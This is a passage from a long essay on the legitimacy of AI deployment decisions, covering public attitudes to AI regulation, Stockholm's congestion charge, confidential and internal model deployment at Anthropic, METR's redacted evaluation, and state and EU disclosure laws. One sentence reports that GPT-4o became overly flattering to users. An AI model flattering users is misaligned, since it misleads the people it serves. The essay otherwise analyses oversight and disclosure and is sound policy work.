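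### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

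Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, was developed by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. That gap was roughly four times the effect of either who developed the proposal or where it applied. The preference for safety was similar across the three uses of AI and strongest among people who thought AI risky. It appeared in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant.

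This experiment gives only limited support to a sceptic's view that people care far more about results than about who decides. Safety was the stated purpose of a rule, and respondents never saw whether the rule made anyone safer. The choice between governments and firms is also a poor stand-in for procedure, because none of the proposals mentioned whether the public would have a say or whether anyone would publish the reasons. The experiment therefore did not measure how much people care about voice or openness.

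People also seem to care more about who governs when they have other options. In the US survey behind *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, respondents chose among six arrangements for overseeing AI, including the US government, a private company and no oversight at all. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had earlier said American dominance in AI was very important.

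Even people who care only about safety have a reason to care about procedure, because they usually cannot check whether a model is safe. In a British survey reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until someone has proved them safe, even if this slows things down. To meet that demand, a company has to show others that its product is safe. Esaiasson and colleagues mention a related theory from the psychologists Kees van den Bos and Allan Lind, that fair procedures help people who are unsure how to evaluate an outcome.

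The sceptics' view therefore works best for capabilities whose effects users can quickly see. Users could tell within days that GPT-4o had become overly flattering, without knowing how OpenAI had tested it. They can't judge in the same way whether a model would help someone build a weapon. For risks like that, the public has to rely mostly on the developer's testing and its willingness to share the results, and people may have to treat a bad procedure as evidence of a bad result.

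### Stockholm's congestion charge

The sceptics can also argue that a deployer should not worry much about opposition before a launch, because experience will change people's minds. They can point to Stockholm's charge on cars entering and leaving the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that 43% of people with an opinion supported the charge in 2004, and 34% did in 2005, shortly before it began. In January 2006 the city started a trial, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. By April support was 53%, and in September the same share voted in a referendum to keep the charge. It became permanent in 2007, and by 2011 support had reached 68%.

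Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) attributes the rise in support to people seeing the charge work. Eliasson's surveys suggest that this explains at most a small part of the rise. Beliefs about whether the charge reduced congestion changed little and by 2011 were back at roughly their 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid the charge often, it went from 15% to 53%.

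Something other than results must have changed the minds of people who saw no benefit from the charge. Eliasson discusses several possibilities. People may resist any change, and so have opposed first introducing the charge and later removing it. They may have found that the disruption they feared never came. The debate also became less about morality once the parties had stopped fighting over the charge and had earmarked its revenue for a new road. Many people did not notice that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive that year, but when researchers asked again in 2007 about the same period, only 13% said so.

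People may get used to a capability however it arrived, so this kind of habit could also help a quiet deployer. Eliasson finds this troubling and asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose unpopular policies because voters will like them afterwards. Williams's objection to relying on such acceptance also applies here.

Stockholm is weak evidence for quiet deployment, though, because the charge was publicly contested. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. After the election the party agreed to a trial in return for Green Party support for the national government. Newspapers covered the dispute almost daily for about four years. Opponents asked for a referendum, and the authorities agreed to hold it after the trial and switched the charge off before the vote. Residents could try the charge, see its effects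 and then reject it, so in the terms used here it was an open rollout with a very strong form of influence.

The case also contains some evidence that procedure mattered. Opponents most often argued that the charge lacked democratic legitimacy because the mayor's party had broken its promise. Before the trial, support fell most among people who did not expect to pay, which self-interest cannot easily explain. Eliasson suggests that the broken promise may have upset them, or that anti-car rhetoric may have alienated drivers. He also thinks that the referendum and the later agreement among the parties gave the charge the legitimacy it had lacked.

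Stockholm was not a model of open argument either. Isaksson and Richardson (2009), in *Building legitimacy for risky policies*, found that city leaders kept adjusting the trial and the referendum as political risks appeared, and won acceptance partly by avoiding difficult questions about how people should move around the city. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes. A majority of all votes combined opposed the charge, but only municipalities where opponents were likely to win had arranged these extra votes.

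People do not always come to support a policy after experiencing it, either. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, despite even stronger opposition than in Stockholm, largely because its politicians wanted the national infrastructure money that came with it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, which compares the two cities ten years after Stockholm's trial, reports that support rose in Stockholm and fell in Gothenburg. According to *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, support rose after the charges began, then declined slightly after officials revised them. Two cities are too few to show why support changed differently in each, but a deployer who counts on people getting used to a system is taking a risk.

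### What acceptance leaves out

Defenders of procedure can accept nearly all of the Swedish findings and still argue that Esaiasson and colleagues measured the wrong thing. Participants rated how willing they were to accept and comply with a decision. Kim and colleagues treat this as one of three meanings of legitimacy, along with trust in an institution and the belief that its decisions are rightful. A person can comply with a decision, or keep using a product, while denying that anyone had the right to impose it. Someone who needs ChatGPT for work may accept every update OpenAI makes and still want the government to take such decisions away from the company.

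Procedure seems to matter more when researchers ask about fairness or rightfulness instead of compliance. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. In all twelve, people thought a process in which citizens took part was fairer than one in which representatives decided alone, even when the result went against them. Losers were still less satisfied than winners, but Werner and Marien argue that losers' views of a participatory process should instead be compared with the views they would have of the usual one.

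Kim and colleagues found something similar when they asked 2,083 South Korean adults about a new park and a merger of local schools. People thought the decision process was more legitimate if the local government had organised citizen forums, whether or not they liked the decision. The gain was large among people who distrusted elites and minimal among others. If that carries over to AI, consultation would help most with the people who are most suspicious of technology companies, who are also the people whose suspicions a secret launch would be most likely to confirm.

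Most deployers cannot give everyone the outcome they want. A company can make a model safer or more useful, but if some people want face recognition in glasses and others want it banned, any decision will disappoint somebody. The outcome matters more to each person than the procedure does, but the deployer can improve the procedure for winners and losers alike. Even a small gain in acceptance among the losers may be worthwhile, though the Swedish experiments suggest that it will often be close to zero.

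The kind of decision also matters. Esaiasson and colleagues studied policy decisions, which affect many people at once, while most earlier research concerned decisions about individuals, such as a police stop or a building permit application. They cite the psychologists Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind, who suggest that procedure may matter less when citizens react together to something like a tax rise. A general release of a chatbot resembles a tax rise because millions of people get the same change on the same day. An AI system that rejects someone's job application or benefit claim is more like an official deciding on a building permit. Procedure probably matters more to people whom a system judges than to people who merely use it.

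Fair procedures could also build trust in an authority over the long run even when they do little for any particular decision, as Esaiasson and colleagues accept. AI developers release models repeatedly to much the same public, and sooner or later one of the releases will go badly. People may then be more willing to believe the explanation of a company that has dealt openly with them. The Swedish experiments could not have detected this effect, because participants gave their ratings straight after a single decision.

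## The case for keeping some deployment decisions confidential

Openness may earn a company public trust over many releases, but it can also do damage. For example, a developer that publishes a working method for breaking into hospital computers helps criminals. Defenders of confidentiality therefore think a deployer may keep particular facts secret if it says that it is doing so and publicly defends the rule it is following. This argument usually justifies withholding the details of a capability, and much less often the fact that somebody is using it.

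### Four reasons for saying less

One reason is that people could misuse the details. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a few that maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document and practically unique to it. The hash does not reveal the flaw to attackers, but once the flaw is repaired and Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not changed its account.

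Another reason is that disclosure could help rivals or hostile states. A published technique for speeding up AI research would also speed up less careful developers. Outsiders find this reason hard to assess because a company wants to protect a lucrative method whether or not it is dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons, explaining that some safety information could help attackers and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Withholding information to slow rivals may also keep them from learning things that would make them more careful. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.

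A developer may also have unfinished safeguards. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and said that it first needed better ways to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable, which it planned to refine on a less risky model. Unfinished safeguards are a good reason to limit who can use a model but a poor reason to hide that it exists, since attackers gain little from knowing about a model they cannot reach. There is a stronger case for keeping the safeguards' weak points confidential, because publishing them would show people how to get around the safeguards.

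The last reason for confidentiality is that a preliminary finding may make headlines before anyone knows what it means, and the early alarm could distort public debate. The evidence is often ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that much of the non-public evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. But a developer can usually publish an uncertain finding and explain the uncertainty. This reason therefore justifies little more than a short delay to check the result. With a longer delay, the developer would be deciding when the public is ready to hear bad news about its own product.

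A deployer that wants to avoid criticism can easily cite any of these reasons instead. One test is whether the reason for secrecy would still hold if the deployer had no critics. Disclosing an unrepaired flaw would still be dangerous, and a rival could still copy a training method, but Meta's plan to launch face recognition while its critics were busy would have no point. A second test is whether the deployer keeps more secret than the reason justifies. The danger of publishing an exploit doesn't justify hiding the model that found it, and a reason to keep something from attackers is not automatically a reason to keep it from a regulator. Deployers often have mixed motives, and a sound reason remains sound even if disclosure would also be embarrassing.

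### Second-order publicity

The political theorist Dennis Thompson examines the same problem in government in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, yet some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew about them. Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret only if they justify the secrecy in a process that is not itself secret. For example, a city can debate in public whether the police should have unmarked cars and what they may use them for, without publishing the number plates.

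This requirement, second-order publicity, is stricter than Kant's test, which a deployer could pass without disclosing anything. Thompson's requirement is that someone state the rule and defend it to people who can respond.

It is less clear that second-order publicity works for companies. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's defence, analyses secret uses of state power through the "content-independent" character of political authority. An authority's decision is supposed to give people a reason to comply because of who made it, whatever it says. If so, a decision that people have not seen might still bind them, but only if they already have reason to accept the body that made it. Voters can remove a government that abuses its secrecy rules. An AI developer can publish and defend its own secrecy rule, but nobody outside the company voted for that rule.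 Publishing it therefore lets people challenge the company's secrecy without giving the company the authority of a legislature.

For AI deployment, the idea can serve as a short test:

1. **Is the existence of the secret known?** People cannot challenge a secret they have never heard of.
2. **Is the rule public?** It should say what kind of information the deployer withholds and why, precisely enough that a critic could argue that a particular secret falls outside it.
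3. **Does an independent body see the content?** Otherwise the deployer alone decides whether its secrets fit its rule.
4. **Does the secrecy end?** A date or a specified event allows the public to judge the decision later, even if it could not do so at the time.

The questions about an independent body and an end date go beyond what second-order publicity strictly requires. They are included because a company could otherwise announce a reasonable rule and then use it to hide whatever it liked. Almost every quiet deployment fails the first question. Anthropic's buried disclosure of its covert limit on Claude Fable 5 passes only on a generous reading.

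### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would restrict access. Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it.

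Anthropic made the restriction on Mythos Preview public and released a system card that disclosed a good deal about the model. But the announcement came after Anthropic and many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Mythos Preview was a quiet deployment during that period, for the strong reason that early notice would have prompted attackers to hurry before defenders had started.

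The rule was only partly public. Anthropic explained why it was restricting the model and what would have to change before models like it could reach ordinary users. Its announcement did not explain how it had chosen the organisations, beyond the importance of their software. Simon Willison, a developer who was not a partner, found the overall reasoning persuasive and accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). His reaction suggests that second-order publicity can give outsiders enough information to agree or disagree with a restriction, but it is only one reaction, from someone who knows software well.

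Independent scrutiny was weaker. Anthropic said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. It gave no outside body authority over who got access. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before deployment, as a minister told MPs in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), but developers take part voluntarily. That September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

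On the last question, Anthropic did better than most. It promised to disclose the details of each flaw after a repair and to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The Mythos line is still restricted, but in October Anthropic opened three tiers of access, covering Claude Mythos 5.1 and future models, for which security professionals can apply. That is fairer than access by invitation, because outsiders can put themselves forward. But while Anthropic can disclose a flaw once someone repairs it, nothing obliges it to open its strongest models to everyone.

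### Who gets the restricted model

The main criticism of restricted access is that it concentrates power. Mythos Preview went to some of the world's largest technology companies, including its developer's biggest rivals in AI, and they could secure their products months before smaller competitors. A tool that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in other people's. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), a user-run guide, only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 as of September 2026. That would leave a hospital network in Kenya or a bank in Brazil without the tool, even though they face the same attackers.

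Anthropic can reply that the benefits spread further than the access. Its model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a repair protects everyone who runs the software. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped attackers as well as small firms. These are good answers to the complaint that restricting access is selfish, but they don't address the complaint that one company decided who would be protected first, with no appeal for anyone it left out. In procedural terms, selecting neutrally matters as much as having a sound reason to select at all.

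Restricting a model's release also leaves the developer's own access unchanged. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with vastly more computing power. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons may therefore gain power relative to everyone else for as long as the restriction lasts. It has to show that someone outside the company is monitoring how it uses the model, and this part of the test matters most for internal use.

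### METR's redacted assessment

In 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is one of the closest looks outsiders have had at internal deployment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff. METR did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not receive it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

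METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, again with considerable uncertainty. One estimate it could publish, based on a composite of many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence in its overall conclusion therefore depended partly on evidence that readers could not see.

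METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The assessment easily passes the first question of the test. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much more than most corporate reports offer.

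The rule was public too, but it was broad. Almost any detail of a leading developer's research methods might help another developer, so the rule gives critics little to argue with. Brinsa reports that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the same ground but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The safety reason for the redactions is serious, since Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and publishing methods for faster research would work against that. But a company that cared only about staying ahead would want the same redactions.

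METR, an independent body, did see the content and has shown that it will contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, alongside the main assessment, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

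This second review also shows why it matters that somebody reads the private version. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was not false, but it left out this doubt, which nobody outside the company would have known about without METR. Disclosing the doubt would not have taught a rival anything about how to train a model, so the reason Anthropic gave for its later redactions would not justify leaving it out.

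METR's independence has limits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its access to Anthropic's data depends on Anthropic's consent. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. An evaluator that wants to return has some reason not to push too hard, even if it never acts on that reason.

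Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but could form their own view on hard questions of judgement. They could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment fell short of this, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Less had been kept secret in earlier work. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk earlier in the year, it saw the five passages missing from the public text. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The evidence became more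 secret as the findings became more alarming. This may be because the most alarming evidence was also the most useful to rivals, but outsiders cannot check.

The assessment fails the last question, because Anthropic has not said when, or under what conditions, it will release the redacted evidence. Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. A week later White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company would "continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same heading and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons not to publish the material do not rule out showing it in confidence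 to a committee doing essential scrutiny.

Byrne's argument is strong, because fear of helping rivals is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, not from a committee of MPs. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a British committee has no special claim on an American company, but White makes neither point in the letter. Mowshowitz, a commentator who would have preferred fewer redactions, accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic may reasonably choose who sees the evidence first, but it is harder to defend letting the company under examination decide whether any elected body ever sees it.

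### Models that stay inside the company

The METR assessment also shows that a public launch date can reveal little about when a model starts to matter. Brinsa argues that one of the most useful facts in the assessment is the date when most Anthropic employees could first use a given model. By the time the public hears of a model, it may have been helping to build its successor for months.

Anthropic discloses some of this in its risk reports, but late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased model that appears in the August edition only as "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The August edition described the situation as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz comments that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic may have held the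 model back because it was too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to rivals. Each of these could be a good reason not to sell it, but none explains why the public should learn only afterwards that staff are using it.

Pausing a release does not solve this problem. In late November an MP asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Unless a pause also covers work inside the company, it lengthens the period in which only the developer has the model. A developer could meet the confidentiality test here, with little disadvantage to itself, by announcing when a model begins to do privileged internal work, keeping the technical details secret, and letting an evaluator see the rest. Rivals would learn something about the company's pace from the announcement, but not how to match it.

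### What the law requires

A secrecy rule set by a legislature has been debated by elected representatives, unlike a company's own policy. California's SB 53 partly provides such a rule. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker. The public can therefore know that something was withheld and under what rule. But the law doesn't require developers to routinely show the full text to anyone, or to release it later. The trade-secrets ground is also about as broad as the rule Anthropic applied to METR.

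SB 53 imposes four main duties. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, how they govern internal use. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Summaries of internal-use risk assessments are due to the state every three months, or on another written schedule, and large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that state officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, although the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

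An analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes that narrowed the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of risk assessments for models that developers use internally. Only the confidential summaries remain for those models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Mandatory audits are an important advance on METR's position, because a developer cannot simply decline to invite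 the auditor. Whether the public benefits directly will depend on how much the auditor may publish.

The EU AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but most of their other documentation goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model.

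A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. The Act's duties mostly concern models that a company places on the European market, so it is less certain that they cover models used only inside the company.

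| Law | Public disclosure | Confidential reporting | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Framework, with changes published within 30 days; transparency report before or at release | Internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, sooner if lives are in imminent danger | None required; large developers must say whether outside evaluators took part |
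| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours | None comparable to Illinois's |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training content; under the code, some summaries of risk reports | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | Outside evaluation in many cases, under the code |

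None of these duties gives the public a formal voice before a particular deployment. A transparency report can appear on the day of the launch, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Confidential reports and audits let officials or experts review a decision, but give the people it affects no say. The published framework comes closest. Since it appears before the releases it governs, anyone can read the developer's criteria and object to them in advance, though the developer does not have to reply.

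The public had some say earlier, when legislators debated these laws and the Commission consulted outside groups on the code. This is the kind of publicity Thompson's argument calls for, and it gives secrecy under these laws a better claim to acceptance than secrecy under a company's private policy. But a voter's support for the reporting system in SB 53 does not amount to consent to the deployment of any particular model.

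## The case that disclosure without influence is not enough

A developer can publish its plans, reasons and test results and still ignore everyone who objects. Critics of corporate consultation think such a rollout can be as illegitimate as a quiet one, because the people affected have just as little power over it.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) make this argument philosophically in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that a just society lets people take part in determining their own actions and the conditions in which they act. They argue that if an AI system shapes what a group of people can do, that group should have democratic control over the system's development and use. In their view, the people affected should not be "merely given a say without being taken seriously", even if taking them seriously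 would not improve the system.

Advance notice is useful even when people have no influence over the decision. It gives users time to leave and opponents time to organise, as the groups opposing face recognition in Meta's glasses did once they learned of the plan. But people without influence must still hope that the deployer gives in to pressure.

### From notice to shared decision

The public can have more or less influence over an announced rollout, depending on what people may do once they know about it.

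| Arrangement | What affected people can do | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn of the decision before it takes effect | The deployer | A developer publishes a launch date and its reasons |
| Consultation | Give views that the deployer is free to ignore | The deployer | A developer asks users which rules a chatbot should follow |
| Contestation | Exercise a standing right to challenge the decision | Someone other than the deployer, at least on the point in dispute | A disability group appeals to a regulator that can suspend a launch |
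| Shared decision | Vote, or hold a veto | The public, alone or with the deployer | Stockholm's referendum on its congestion charge |

The important step is moving from consultation to contestation. In a consultation, the deployer chooses the question, the participants and what to do with the answers. Contestation lets people raise matters the deployer would rather leave alone. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, compare contestation to the way citizens can challenge official decisions through courts and ombudsmen. They argue that it works only if people can organise, several bodies hold power and check one another, and the public has information from sources other than the company.

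AI companies offer little of this. According to Cohen and Suzor, most existing routes let an individual appeal against a particular output, such as the removal of a post, and few let a group challenge a policy. Lawsuits often require a definite injury, which rules out many objections to a product that nobody has used yet. Outside groups therefore tend to rely on personal contacts or public scandal. Even an official advisory role may not help, because advisers can embarrass a company by resigning but cannot stop its plans. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together after the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

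Some evidence suggests that people value influence over an automated decision more than an explanation of it. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. People may have valued the power to change the result, or they may have tried alternatives and found nothing better. A developer could learn from either possibility, since both depend on people having a real chance to try something else.

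These results concern fairness. Arnesen's experiments suggest that influence may do little for acceptance, so the case for giving people influence cannot depend on opponents accepting the decision as a result.

### When a hearing backfires

Consultation can also do harm. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues studied how people react to an unfair allocation after having a chance to give their opinion. Those who had spoken, and then learned that a peer also thought the allocation unfair, could be less satisfied than people who had never had a say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect.

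A likely reason is that having a say makes people expect to get what they want, as Hildreth, Moore and Blader argued in 2014. People who were never asked can suppose the decision-maker didn't know the objections, but people who objected, lost, and then met others who agreed with them have more reason to think the hearing was a sham.

The frustration effect is an exception, since researchers have found much more often that voice makes people think better of a procedure, even when they lose. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how New Jersey introduced non-binding arbitration in the 1980s to relieve its courts of small car-accident claims. Arbitration drew more cases away from private settlement than from trial, and the share of claims settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving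 money. However, they were telling it to an arbitrator who then ruled on their claims.

Voice can help even without influence, as it did for the students who spoke late in the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley. The experimenter told these students that the decision was final, listened to them, and then calmly and reassuringly repeated the decision. The students who spoke early saw the experimenter move the workload towards what they had asked for, so some of their higher ratings may have come from visible influence and not from the timing alone.

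In two laboratory experiments, *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* compared people who could speak before a leader's decision with people who could speak only afterwards. Speaking afterwards led to more negative emotions and a greater wish to withdraw, but only if the leader seemed highly confident. A company that announces a launch with great certainty and then invites comments may therefore get a worse reaction than one that admits it could be wrong.

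Voice seems most likely to backfire when people expected to have influence, saw no sign of it, and found others who shared their grievance. Chatbot users can find thousands of people with the same complaint within hours, whereas students in a laboratory usually have nobody to discuss it with. The frustration effect may therefore be more common after a product launch than in experiments, though nobody has tested this directly for AI.

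Announcing a decision that nobody can change has another drawback. MacCoun reports that the effect of voice is smaller when people simply lack it than when someone explicitly denies it to them. A quiet launch leaves the public's exclusion unstated, at least until the launch is exposed, while announcing that the decision is final makes the exclusion explicit.

### Selling the decision

If people feel better after a hearing that could not have changed anything, authorities can use hearings to make bad decisions acceptable. The students who spoke after the decision felt they had more control over it than those who had not spoken, although the experimenter had told them they had none. Lind and his colleagues warned that the effect would be even more likely where a decision-maker hides that people's input is useless.

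MacCoun describes a civil lawsuit in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer thought she might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, seated her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story. She then accepted the settlement. She may have been glad to speak, and the terms may have been good, but her testimony could not change them.

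David Thacher's *The Limits of Procedural Justice* describes something similar in policing. Garry McCarthy, who ran Chicago's police from 2011, wanted officers to explain each street stop respectfully, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in the first two years. Thacher objects that this approach improves how the police stop people but doesn't address whether they should stop so many. A person usually can't tell whether an officer had a lawful reason, and may take politeness as a sign that there was one. Commanders who train officers to be polite while pressing them to make doubtful stops exploit that inference.

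The public is in much the same position with AI safety, since most people cannot test a model. A well-run public forum on how a chatbot should talk about religion might reassure people about a model whose dangers the forum never discussed. Thacher expects such tactics to stop working, since people may come to see canned explanations and comment cards as ploys. If a company repeatedly consults the public without changing anything, its honest consultations might then fail too.

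None of this shows that developers should stop consulting people. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because authorities can exploit people's wish to be heard, but the same wish also lets people with conflicting interests cooperate. MacCoun suggests checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does. For a developer, that would mean asking participants what they think their input can change, then publishing what it did change. If most of them think they are helping to decide whether to launch a product when the launch date is already fixed, the consultation is misleading, however courteous it is.

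### What developers have asked the public

Studies published in 2023, based on interviews with people who worked in commercial AI labs, found that the labs gave the public little say. In one, by Lara Groves and colleagues and cited by Cohen and Suzor, labs tended to run quick consultations on narrow questions instead of involving the public in choosing what to build. In another, consultation usually covered a single component, such as the user interface. These studies describe the industry when ChatGPT was new, and several large developers began more ambitious efforts to involve the public in 2023.

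Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that experiments with public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own through Polis, an online platform that identifies groups of people who vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers sought a sample that matched the country by age, gender, income and geography, but they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. They added this screening because participants in the unscreened pilots had been confused and had wandered off topic. It excluded people who knew little about AI, even though they may still have to live with it.

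Anthropic kept the rules that had support in both of the main opinion groups, and about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with its own list. It then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions measured. Public input did not make the model worse, which is evidence against the view that ordinary people cannot help design one.

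The participants had no say over whether or when to release a model. CIP described the aim as public input into how models behave, and it removed statements about what the product could do rather than the values it should follow. One removed statement proposed keeping AI from people with a criminal record. That was a proposal about who should get the technology, and the rules of the exercise excluded it.

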